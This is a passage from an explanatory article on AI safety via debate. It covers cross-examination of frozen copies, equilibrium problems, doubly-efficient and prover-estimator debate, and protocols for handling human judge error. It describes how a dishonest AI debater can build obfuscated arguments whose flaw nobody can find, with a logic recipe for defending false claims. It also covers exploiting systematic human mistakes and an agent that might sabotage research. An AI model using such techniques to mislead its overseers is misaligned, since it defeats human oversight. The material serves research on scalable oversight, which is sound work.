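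Allowing one dissent in ten, as the formal protocol does, would help here too if the judge saw the tally of answers instead of one chosen answer. An honest debater with 95% consistency would then look inconsistent 8.6% of the time instead of 40%. A debater whose copies split evenly between two answers would pass only 2.1% of the time. The tally takes very little of the judge's attention, but it doesn't protect against rewording unless the judge also knows how many wordings the opponent tried.

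Training might make debaters more consistent, but Barnes and colleagues worried that a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a partly honest debater no reason to become slightly more honest. A commenter replied that if both debaters lie and many debates end when one is caught, the one who lies more often will usually be caught first, which would reward small improvements. The commenter added that much depends on how judges treat irrelevant points, because a debater who is about to be caught will start arguing that the point doesn't matter.

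### Why there may be no equilibrium

Cross-examination gives a debater a reason to agree with its own copies and also to be unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues suspected that a game with these incentives has no equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side could gain by changing only its own. Every finite game has one if its players never forget anything, but the forgetting that extends debate to NEXP removes this guarantee. If there is no equilibrium, self-play may never settle down.

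Their example, which they don't work out, is rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other. Team members must make the same move or their team loses, and they can't coordinate in secret. Score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, and count it as a draw if both teams fail to match. Suppose each copy on the first team plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, and each copy on the second team with probabilities $r'$, $p'$ and $s'$. Both members of the first team play rock with probability $r^2$, and so on, which gives the team an average score of

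$$r^2(1+s'^2-p'^2) + p^2(1+r'^2-s'^2) + s^2(1+p'^2-r'^2) - (r'^2+p'^2+s'^2)$$

None of the first three brackets can be negative, so the score is a convex, bowl-shaped function of the team's own probabilities. Its highest point is therefore at a corner, where the team always plays the same move. For example, if both teams play each move a third of the time, each scores 0 on average. If one team switches to always playing rock, it always matches, while its opponent still fails to match two-thirds of the time. The average score of the team that switched rises to 2/3.

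The best reply to any strategy is therefore a single move. But two teams that each stick to one move can't be in equilibrium, because a losing team, or either team in a draw, would do better by switching to the move that beats its opponent's. So the game has no equilibrium.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies games like this, in which players forget what they once knew, and mentions copies of a single AI agent as one case. It also proves that a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when it doesn't matter which side commits to its strategy first.

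This test can be applied to the NEXP protocol. Take a formula in which each of the $N$ clauses can be the only broken one. Suppose that Alice's copies make independent random choices, and that Bob has to name a clause without questioning any of them. The result depends on who goes first:

- **Alice fixes her strategy first.** Bob names a clause that her copies' most likely answers break, and she wins with probability at most $3 \cdot 2^{-k}$.
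- **Bob fixes his strategy first.** There must be some clause that he names with probability at most $1/N$. Alice's copies answer from the assignment that breaks only that clause, and she wins with probability at least $1 - 1/N$.

With ten copies per variable and $10^{30}$ clauses, Alice's chance is at most 0.3% if she goes first and almost 100% if Bob goes first. So Barnes and colleagues were right about at least this version of the game.

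In *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen analyse a very similar game. One player has to name the same clause twice without remembering the first choice, and receives a large penalty if the two choices differ. The other player sets the clause's three variables without knowing which clause it is. They prove that this game has an equilibrium exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

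If the formula is satisfiable, the second player answers from a satisfying assignment, and neither player can do better by changing strategy. If it isn't, the penalty forces the first player to name the same clause almost every time, and the second player can make that clause true. But the second player's most likely answers must make some other clause false, and the first player could switch to that clause and win at least one time in eight. In a debate with these incentives, play could settle when Alice is right but not when she is wrong.

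Tewolde and colleagues note that a weaker kind of equilibrium always exists, in which no copy can gain by changing its own move while the others keep to theirs. In the team game, one such equilibrium is for everyone to play each move a third of the time. Training is unlikely to stay there, because it changes all the copies at once, and any small shift that both members of a team make together raises their score.

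### A secret coin or a fixed order

The team game does have an equilibrium if each team can roll a die in secret and have both members play the move it shows. The members then always match, and the game becomes ordinary rock-paper-scissors, in which each team should play each move a third of the time. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) find the same for a coin game in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*. In that game, a forgetful player submits a move in advance, confirms it on the day and forfeits if the two differ. It has an equilibrium if a single random draw at the start decides both moves, but not if the player randomises separately each time.

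Farina's example shows how much a shared coin flip can help a team. Two teammates and an opponent each choose heads or tails, and the team wins if all three choices match. If the teammates choose independently, they can guarantee only a 1/4 chance of winning when they fix their strategy first, but at least 1/2 when the opponent does. If they share a coin flip that the opponent can't see, they can guarantee 1/2 whichever side fixes its strategy first.

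A shared secret also lets Alice avoid being caught by Bob. In the formula game, it creates an equilibrium in which Alice picks the broken clause at random, Bob names a clause at random, and Alice wins with probability exactly $1 - 1/N$, even though she should lose.

The debaters can avoid this conflict by committing publicly in a fixed order. Alice goes first, and Bob sees her notes and questions her copies before he names a clause. Her answers are already fixed, so he has no reason to be unpredictable and can choose the best attack. In rock-paper-scissors, the second team would always win under this order, but in the formula game it doesn't hurt an honest Alice, because a satisfying assignment makes every clause true.

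The 2020 rules would have to change for this to work, since they have both debaters write their arguments at the same time. When both sides have a case to make, a fixed order would bring back the advantage of going last, which simultaneous moves removed.

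## Using frozen copies to check long computations and allow for judge errors

The NEXP protocol needs a debater who can answer consistently from a table of $10^{30}$ entries, which no real system could do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the honest debater to polynomial time and prove that debate can check any computation that debater can run. The judge checks a single step, and the honest debater wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The method is "doubly" efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

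The theorems cover a much smaller class of problems than NEXP. They apply only to computations that a person could have checked by reading the full record, however tedious that would be.

### Naming the first wrong step

The computation is a program that runs for $T$ steps and can query a person with yes-or-no questions of up to $l$ bits. The program may be a set of instructions in plain English. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest. The program can query a person to decide whether a flaw is clear.

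Alice claims that the program's answer is yes, and Bob disputes it:

1. Alice writes out the result of every step.
2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong, and the earlier results that the step used.
3. The judge reads those results and redoes the step. If the step was a question to a person, the judge asks a person.

If Alice is right, she can write down the program's true run, and every step will pass. If she is wrong, Bob runs the program himself and looks for the first step where her record differs from his. Everything before that step is correct, so it had the right inputs and Alice gave the wrong result. Bob needs the first difference because later steps may follow correctly from her mistake.

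The theorem bounds three costs, each up to a constant factor:

- The honest debater needs time of order $T \log T$. Either debater runs the program once, and each step can take time $\log T$ because it takes about that many bits to keep track of a position in the program's memory.
- The judge needs time of order $l \log T$. A question to a person may be made up of $l$ earlier results, each with an address of about $\log T$ bits.
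- The judge puts a constant number of questions to people, in this case at most one.

Suppose a program has $T = 2^{20}$ steps, or about a million, and each step's result is one bit. Alice's record is then a file of about 131 kilobytes. Bob needs 20 bits to name a step, and the judge redoes that step. If the step is to decide whether a paragraph describes a clear flaw, software can follow the addresses and a person reads one paragraph.

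The same paper has a protocol without cross-examination that uses the halving method described earlier. The debaters' time is still of order $T \log T$, and the judge still asks people a constant number of questions. But the judge also has to check every memory state Alice wrote down, which takes time of order $S \log T$ for a program that uses $S$ bits of memory. With $S$ = 100,000 and a million steps, the judge has to check 20 states totaling 2 million bits, about twice the length of Alice's complete record in the protocol with cross-examination. Doubling the number of steps would add another 100,000 bits, whereas with cross-examination it would add one bit to the number Bob uses to name a step.

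The published proof assumes that Bob correctly reports which earlier results a step used. If he could misreport them, he might make a correct step look wrong. To prevent this, Alice could note beside each step where its inputs were written. Bob could challenge a false note by pointing to a later step that overwrote the input, and the resources needed would stay of the same order.

### A file in place of a frozen copy

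The judge only reads selected parts of the transcript, and nobody questions an isolated copy. The paper still calls this cross-examination, and its definition allows both methods. Alice's record is saved before Bob names a step, so she can't change it to suit his choice.

A frozen copy is more useful when the record is too long to send or store. The judge can save Alice's state after she has run the program and ask a copy for one result at a time, much as Guan and colleagues do with their rewindable prover. A copy with no memory of the run would have to repeat up to a million steps to answer a question about the last step.

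Alice can also propose the plan herself. The program then checks her plan and the reasons she gives for it, and the debate is about one step of the check. This extends the method to the human counterpart of NP, problems where a good answer is hard to find but a person with enough time could verify it.

People answer the judge's questions only during training. The debaters have to predict what people would say at every other step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume the debaters can do this very accurately, but acknowledge that this may be too optimistic. After training, a user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects to a step.

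### Judgements that vary

People may disagree about whether a study is flawed, so the paper also has a protocol for answers that vary at random. At each step, Alice states the probability that the result is 1. For example, she might say that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in a study. The debaters then draw a random number between 0 and 1, and the result is 1 if the number is no greater than Alice's probability. If Bob thinks her probability is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge asks many people the same question. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

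This protocol uses isolated copies only to draw the random number. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point, which is uniformly random as long as one of the numbers is. Neither copy knows the other number, so it can't adjust its own to get a convenient total. Random numbers from an outside source work just as well, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses them.

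The cost depends on how sensitive the program is to small changes in people's answers. A program has sensitivity $K$ if shifting every answer's probability by at most $\delta$ shifts the probability of the final output by at most $K\delta$. The judge needs a number of answers of order $K^2$, which is constant if $K$ doesn't grow with $T$. The constant is enormous, however. The proof has the judge take

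$$192\, d^2 \ln 100 \quad\text{answers, where } d = \lceil 150K \rceil$$

With $K = 1$, this is about 20 million answers to a single question. The judge needs this many to notice if Alice's probability is off by a fraction of a percentage point. A more careful proof could allow a larger error, but as in opinion polling, even a margin of three percentage points takes about a thousand answers. The proof also guarantees only that the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, so one would have to repeat the debate and take the majority verdict.

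Sensitive programs need far more human answers. For the earlier contract, in which all 10,000 passages must be correct, $K$ can be about 10,000, which multiplies the number of answers by 100 million. If people's answers never varied, one answer would be enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their method saves human effort when $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{T}$, which is 1,024 for a program of $2^{20}$ steps.

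### When running the whole computation is too expensive

Even without noise, both debaters have to carry out the whole computation. Suppose Alice supports a claim with $q$ smaller claims, supports each of those with $q$ more, and continues for $d$ levels. Checking everything takes time of order $q^d$. With $q = 99$ and $d = 5$, there are about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom level. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point out that doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgement, but the debaters must still do all this work, which is infeasible in most cases.

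Their alternative is for Bob to check a random sample. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one of the papers she counted at random and has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a misreported one. The debate continues with that paper, which Alice has to back up in the same way.

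After five levels like this, Bob catches a lie with probability at least $1/4^5$, or about one in a thousand. Repeating the debate 5,000 times brings the chance of missing a lie below 1% and still takes far less work than checking 9.5 billion claims. Alice states all her answers at each level before Bob draws his sample, so this protocol also relies on commitment.

If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, one misreported paper could change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules therefore make her lose if her argument is too sensitive to a few errors. Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number $\rho$, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in this one. They prove that if human judgment is treated as a black box, Bob and the judge together need on the order of $\rho^d$ questions, so no other protocol can do much better. For a contract that a single bad passage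 would spoil, $\rho$ is the number of passages, and sampling saves no work.

### How few bits the judge can read

*Debate is efficient with your time* measures only how much the judge reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript combined, that the judge must read to decide it correctly under the best possible rules. The transcript can be any length, and the debaters can have unlimited computing power.

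If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question, the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. After reading each bit, the judge can go to one of two places next, depending on the bit's value. A judge who reads $k$ bits can therefore look at fewer than $2^k$ places across all possible debates, and those places must include every bit of the question. For a million-bit question, this gives the earlier minimum of roughly 20 bits. Reading at random hardly helps, since a judge who may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least $\log_2 n - 3$ bits.

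The two upper bounds apply to problems that a circuit can solve. In the first, the debaters start at the circuit's output and take turns choosing which input of the current gate to follow, until they reach a bit of the question. The judge reads all their choices and that bit, so the total is at most the circuit's depth plus one, which is a lot to read if the circuit is deep.

The second bound is the earlier figure of $\log_2 m + 3$ bits for a circuit of $m$ gates, or 23 bits for $2^{20}$ gates. It comes from letting Bob point to a wrong gate in Alice's record. Bob can't misreport which inputs the gate uses, because the wiring is fixed before the debate starts.

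Cross-examination also gives half of the paper's main theorem. The theorem states that the problems a judge can decide by reading of order $\log n$ bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This is PSPACE with some extra help, namely an advice string of polynomial length that may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself. The two halves of the proof are:

- **From PSPACE/poly to few bits.** Every problem in the class has an ordinary debate with a judge whose computation fits in a circuit of polynomial size. Applying the second bound to that circuit cuts the judge's reading to order $\log n$ bits.
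- **From few bits to PSPACE/poly.** A judge who reads $a \log_2 n$ bits can look at fewer than $n^a$ places in all possible debates. The debaters can skip any round that the judge never reads, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. A table of polynomial size can then tell the judge where to look next, and the advice string supplies that table.

It would be hard to prove that any problem in P needs much more reading. A proof that a problem in P requires reading $\log_2 n + 6$ bits would also show that it needs circuits of at least $8n$ gates, but the best lower bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem is about $5n$.

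These counts are in bits, so they don't measure how much work a person would do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the count changes when the judge has to consult people, and whether it stays logarithmic when the debaters have limited computing power.

### A frozen copy that overrides the judge

All of these protocols assume that people's answers are right, or at least vary around the right probability. But people also make systematic mistakes, and asking more people doesn't help if most of them make the same one. In slides for a 2024 conference, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed this problem as future work because debaters could exploit questions that people reliably get wrong. Training debaters to win would reward them for finding such questions.

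In 2025, Geoffrey Irving proposed letting Bob override some of people's answers. He assumed that people are wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones. Bob chooses a rule, called a classifier, that marks at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, and he may replace people's answers to those questions with whatever he likes.

If Alice's argument depends on a human mistake, Bob can mark the question and correct the answer. If her argument is sound, he can change some correct answers to wrong ones, but she still wins if enough other evidence supports her. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when there is an argument for her claim that still holds no matter which fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions are answered wrongly.

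The classifier has to say yes or no for every possible question, so Bob can't write it out. For questions of 1,000 bits, it would have $2^{1000}$ entries. Irving uses a frozen copy instead:

1. The system gives Bob the question under debate and saves his state. Irving calls the saved copy Cliff.
2. To find out whether the classifier marks some question, one asks Cliff, then resets it.
3. The system draws random questions and checks that Cliff doesn't mark too many of them.
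4. Alice and Bob hold the debate. Whenever it needs a person's answer, the system asks Cliff about the question. If Cliff marks it, Bob sets the answer.

Alice and Bob come after the freeze, so Irving expects them to be able to predict what Cliff will do. Resetting Cliff stops it from changing its answers during the debate.

The check in step 3 takes little human effort because Cliff answers the sampled questions. Suppose the limit is 1% and Cliff marks 2%. In a sample of 10,000 questions, it will mark about 200, compared with about 100 at the limit. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

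Irving concedes that before the debate starts, Cliff would need a settled policy on which of people's possible answers to reject, including answers to questions that nobody has thought of yet. He suggests building the classifier gradually as the debate moves to narrower claims, but he doesn't know how. Simply dividing the 1% among the branches of the argument wouldn't work, because different branches may need answers to the same questions. If the debaters have limited computing power, the method may protect only against errors that follow a fairly simple pattern.

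### One percent of which questions?

The limit $\varepsilon$ means little unless we specify which questions it applies to. Irving considers two possibilities, the first being the questions people normally get. But debaters may steer towards very unusual questions, which together might make up less than 1% of the questions people normally get. People could then be wrong about every question in a debate while being right 99% of the time overall.

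Bob would also have too much power. Suppose the debate is about whether the melting iceberg makes the tub overflow. The questions that matter to this debate are a tiny share of all the questions people get, so Bob could override people's judgements on every one of them without reaching the limit, and an honest Alice would lose. A commenter raised this problem, using the example of whether a particular program ever stops running. Freezing Bob before he has seen the question would keep him from targeting it, but then Cliff would need to know people's mistakes on every subject.

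The second possibility is the questions that come up in debates between trained debaters. Bob could then override only 1% of the judgements that matter, and the system can observe which questions come up. But this requires a much stronger assumption about people, that they are right 99% of the time on questions chosen by debaters who gain from their mistakes.

Choosing $\varepsilon$ is also difficult, because many of the questions have no known right answer to check people's answers against. Irving suggests having teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions to roughly estimate the error rate. He also suggests raising $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lowering it a little. That would find the largest error rate the system can tolerate, but the true error rate might be higher.

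Chen and colleagues also require the result to hold when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of answers are wrong, but their spot checks only catch a prover who misreports what people would say. Bob's overrides are meant to correct a person who is sincerely wrong, which the spot checks don't do.

*Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes existing debate protocols, including cross-examination, as "insufficient in at least some way". Several of its problems concern prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol in which one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. That protocol dropped the debaters' counterarguments. AISI asks whether a new version could restore them, along with cross-examination, without losing the protocol's advantages. It also asks whether the estimator could block questions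 that exploit systematic human error.

The list includes a related problem about combining evidence. Many arguments look robust because several pieces of evidence support them, but those pieces may share a source, or people may misjudge them all in the same way. AISI notes that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time. One bias could therefore defeat an argument with nine separate supports, even though the argument would survive nine unrelated mistakes spread over different questions.

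## Flawed arguments that neither debater can pin down

Cross-examination makes a dishonest debater commit to the details of its argument, but the honest debater still has to work out which detail is false. In theory this is easy because the honest debater has unlimited computing power, but a real debater can't search every step of a long argument. The OpenAI team ran into this problem after dealing with ambiguity, and nobody has fully solved it.

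### Knowing that a conclusion is false but not why

According to Barnes and colleagues, Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the distances must be equal, because any difference could drive a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side relied on the Bernoulli principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, provided no energy is lost and the height stays the same. This seemed to give one pipe a higher pressure, which should make its water squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong, since it didn't rely on friction, but she couldn't say which step failed.

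Frozen copies would not have helped her. She was playing both sides, so she already knew what the dishonest debater meant by every word and how it would answer any question.

A judge might still have found the perpetual motion argument simpler and more convincing, but would then be weighing two whole arguments against each other. The team wanted the judge to decide each debate on one very small claim, because they thought this was more likely to work in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

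### Eight errors in a million cells

A dishonest debater can also build such an argument on purpose. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the debaters dispute how many numbers in a long range have some property. They can count exactly within a short stretch, called a cell here, but have only a rough estimate for anything longer. For a few special ranges, they happen to know the exact total. Suppose they know it for a range of $2^{20}$ cells, about a million, and the dishonest debater claims a total that is eight too high:

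1. It estimates the count for each half of the range. The two estimates add up to about eight less than the total it claimed.
2. It adds half of the difference to each estimate, so each half is now about four too high.
3. When the honest debater challenges one half, it splits that half in the same way. The quarters are about two too high, and the eighths about one.

Counts are whole numbers, so an error of one has to go into one half or the other from then on. The honest debater's own estimates are too rough to show which, and it has to pick a half at random. After 20 rounds, the debate reaches a single cell that both debaters can count. If eight cells are wrong, the chance of ending on one of them is

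$$\frac{8}{2^{20}} \approx 0.0000076$$

or about 8 in a million. The first three choices don't matter much, because there are errors on both sides, but each of the other 17 has an even chance of missing the last error. The dishonest debater is therefore fairly safe when the number of rounds is much larger than $\log_2$ of the number of errors, which is 3 here. Worse estimates would leave more cells wrong, some too high and some too low, and make it easier to catch.

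Cross-examination doesn't change these odds much. If the dishonest debater splits every range by a fixed rule, its copies will always give the same count for the same cell, and the counts will add up. The honest debater can ask for any count, but it can only check the answer by counting the cell itself. It would need to check about 117,000 cells on average before finding a wrong one. A computer might manage that when there are a million cells in total, but not when there are $2^{100}$. Even a copy that answered every question truthfully couldn't point to the error, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where it is either.

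### The obfuscated arguments problem

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate, even if both know there is one. Their main example is about RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. The honest debater says that the number has smaller factors, and supports this with a standard test for primes and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that it has none, picks some number $X$ and argues:

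1. There is no factor below $X$.
2. There is no factor above $X$, apart from the number itself.

At least one of these claims is false, and the dishonest debater chooses $X$ so that both are equally likely to be false. An honest debater who always knew which side to attack could find a factor by halving the range about a thousand times. But much modern encryption depends on nobody having a fast way to factor such numbers.

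The dishonest debater can also claim that some step in the honest debater's proof must be wrong, without being able to say which. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument and a debater who insists that it contains a mistake, but nobody finds a mistake in any step they check. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is better evidence that there isn't one.

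They were more worried about physics. As far as they could tell, every physics question they used allowed an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so this conclusion rests on the experience of a small group of debaters.

They also gave a recipe in formal logic. To argue for a false statement $F$, choose statements $A$, $B$ and $C$ that are unrelated to each other and, as far as either debater can tell, each have an even chance of being true. Claim that $A$ is true and that $A$ implies $F$, then support each of these claims with two more:

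| Claim to support | Supporting claim | When the supporting claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | $B$ implies $A$ | $A$ is false and $B$ is true |
| $A$ | ($B$ implies $A$) implies $A$ | $A$ and $B$ are both false |
| $A$ implies $F$ | $C$ implies ($A$ implies $F$) | $A$ and $C$ are both true |
| $A$ implies $F$ | ($C$ implies ($A$ implies $F$)) implies ($A$ implies $F$) | $A$ is true and $C$ is false |

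Exactly one of the four supporting claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Each further level doubles the number of claims but still has only one false claim, so after 20 levels about one claim in a million is false.

Cross-examination does not help against this recipe, because the dishonest debater can tell its copies to answer as if $A$, $B$, $C$ and $F$ were all true. Every claim in the table is true under those assumptions, so the copies never contradict each other, however many questions they get. The honest debater could find the false claim only by knowing which of $A$, $B$ and $C$ are really true, and neither debater knows that.

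### From NEXP back to MA

The theorem about NEXP still holds, because it is about debaters with unlimited computing power. But Barnes and Christiano now thought they had been too optimistic in hoping that real debaters could use shortcuts to guide a judge through an argument far too long to write out. They concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, we can trust debate only for problems in MA. This class is like NP, except that the algorithm checking the proof may use random numbers and has a small chance of error.

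An argument for a problem in MA is short enough for a debater to write out in full. The debaters could give their complete arguments to a model trained to check steps as a human would, leaving little need for a debate. Doubly-efficient debate accepts this limit and requires the honest debater to do the whole computation.

Barnes and Christiano thought that longer arguments could be trusted only if any wrong argument would have to contain many flaws, so that a random search would find one. Many important decisions don't have arguments like that. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, a case that a layperson could check step by step. The expert's confidence may come from years of seeing which approaches work, and debate has no good way to check that. Barnes and Christiano suggested looking for a restricted class of arguments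 in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or for ways to trust what a model has learned from data without debating each answer.

### Quoting a principle that the opponent accepts

The honest debater might be able to win without finding the flaw in its opponent's argument. Suppose the opponent argues that an inventor's box produces electricity forever, and the judge knows no physics. One suggestion is to ask a copy of the opponent, with no memory of the debate, whether perpetual motion machines are possible. If the copy says no, the honest debater can show the judge that the opponent rejects its own conclusion in other contexts.

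This could work for RSA-2048, but only if the copy doesn't know which side it is on. A copy that doesn't know about the debate has no reason to deny that the standard test for primes is reliable, and the judge then needs only the test's result. Under the 2020 rules, the copy does know its side, because it remembers everything up to the statement in question, so it could reject the principle or say that it doesn't apply.

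Even cross-examining a copy with no memory wouldn't settle the Bernoulli debate. The dishonest debater's copy would agree that perpetual motion is impossible, but the honest debater's copy would agree that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, which is also true under the stated conditions. The judge would then have two principles that both sides accept and two arguments that use them to reach opposite conclusions, and the debaters still couldn't find the mistake in the flawed argument. Quoting a principle that the other side's copy accepted means the honest debater no longer has to defend it, but this is enough to win only if the rest of its argument is short and clear.

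### Making the liar find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take a different approach. Bob no longer has to say which claim is false. He only estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice has to find an error in his estimates. The protocol, which first appeared in June 2025, works as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward that depends on how far his estimate agrees with her answer.
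2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The system randomly marks each subclaim true or false according to Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the current claim would then be true. On average, Alice gains if the results differ from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
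5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debaters return to step 2.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates in step 4.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, and the stakes rise by a fixed factor each round.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to guess, with a one in ten chance of being right. After six such rounds, his chance of finding the error would be one in a million. In this protocol, he can say without contradicting himself that the main claim is false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, she doesn't know whether 90% is too high or too low, so on average she gains nothing from her predictions.

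The main theorem has two parts. For a debate with $d$ rounds of subclaims and a number $\rho$ that measures how fragile Alice's argument is:

- **If Alice is honest**, can answer every subclaim and has an argument no more fragile than $\rho$, she can expect a score of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any Bob.
- **Whatever strategy Alice uses**, some Bob can keep her average score to at most

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

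where $\eta$ can be as small as we like if Bob has enough computing power. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows with the number of subclaims $q$ as $2^{3q}$. That is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten, so each round can have only a few.

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to find him. It builds his strategy by repeatedly correcting his estimates wherever Alice could beat them, which requires knowing the true answers. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a language model to play both roles on reading-comprehension questions. They report that either the prover exploited the estimator's weaknesses or the debates became uninformative. This is weak evidence against the protocol, because the model had only about a billion parameters and they trained the estimator to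 match a stronger model's labels rather than to play the zero-sum game.

### Honest arguments that the protocol rejects

A dishonest Bob can give the same reply that protects an honest one. Suppose Alice's claim is true and depends on all ten of her subclaims, which are also true. Bob can again say that the claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the claim but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim. If Alice divides one of these into ten more, he needs to be only one point off on each. By the last round his probabilities are almost correct, so a human judge penalizes him very little.

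So the protocol can't distinguish a fragile honest argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have it reject both, and require an honest Alice to find a more stable argument. An argument is $\rho$-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most $\varepsilon$ changes the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. The earlier example of the published papers used the same measure.

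If the conclusion needs all ten subclaims, changing one at random affects each subclaim with probability 1/10 but always changes the conclusion, so $\rho$ is 10. If all ten subclaims are true and any six are enough, changing the conclusion requires changing five of them at once, so $\rho$ is 2. With five rounds, an honest Alice's guaranteed score is one in a million in the first case and 1 in 64 in the second. A difference of one in a million would be almost impossible to notice in training.

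The 2025 version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who are now coauthors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) also reported a proof that a claim with enough independent evidence always has a stable argument. The corrected paper doesn't include this proof and leaves open which problems have stable arguments.

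In comments on the 2025 account, Barnes praised the technical work but said that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Jacob Pfau of AISI asked why, and suggested that she might already have known that obfuscation need not make debate less safe, only less useful, but that this would be news to most people who knew about the problem. Barnes replied that she had always seen it that way, and that she didn't think the protocol solved her original examples. She said that one can always avoid being fooled by rejecting anything that might be obfuscated, and that her problem was how to accept long honest arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones.

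Barnes saw some reasons for hope. Under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised, her recipe might not work for every false claim. A better protocol might also check whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. They would know this for the proof about the prime test, but not for the claims about the factors of RSA-2048.

### What is left of cross-examination

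Prover-estimator debate uses something like a frozen copy only in the last round. If the final claim depends on parts of Alice's underlying proof, she must give each part without seeing the rest of the debate. Her answers must come from a single proof, and she can't adjust them to suit the claim under dispute. In earlier rounds, nobody questions copies about what the subclaims mean, so Alice could still define a word differently from one subclaim to the next.

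*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) points out this gap. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs is for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. They say cross-examination prevents shifting definitions while prover-estimator debate doesn't, and they hope a future protocol will combine the two.

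The sketch mentions that debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP but doesn't rely on this result, because the result assumes unlimited computing power. Instead, it calls for a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as an impossibly long process in which simulated human judges consider every branch of the argument. Obfuscated arguments are the main way the two could differ. The sketch takes from prover-estimator debate the hope of avoiding this problem and a more realistic standard of efficiency, under which Bob may need only a polynomial factor more computing power than Alice.

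The sketch also adopts the stability assumption. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to support it, so they leave the evidence box for it blank. They expect the protocol to give no answer when an argument is unstable, which would make the protocol less useful but not unsafe. They don't think anyone can currently make a strong safety case along these lines, partly because training might not find the debaters' best strategies and human judges might make systematic mistakes.

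## What has been tried with people and with language models

Since nobody can reset a human debater's memory, Barnes and colleagues described two substitutes for frozen copies.

### Going back to the earlier round

In the first version, a debater questions the live opponent. If the debater expected the answer, the debate continues. If not, the players go back to the round the question was about. The opponent confirms the answer, which is now binding, and they replay the debate from there.

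In the iceberg debate, suppose the honest debater assumes that "the iceberg's displacement" means the displacement of the ice alone, and so challenges the step from the increase in displacement to the overflow. Two rounds later, the opponent says the phrase always meant the ice and the air, which makes that the wrong step to challenge. The players return to the round where the phrase first came up, the opponent confirms that it means "the ice and the air", and the honest debater challenges the claim that the displacement increases instead.

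An opponent who goes back remembers everything and knows exactly which attack the answer is meant to escape. This doesn't help, because the honest debater can choose a new attack after hearing the answer. Like a frozen copy, the opponent has to answer without knowing which attack will count.

If a debate ends without going back, both players must have predicted every answer they wanted to use. Barnes and colleagues treat this as equivalent to committing to those answers in advance.

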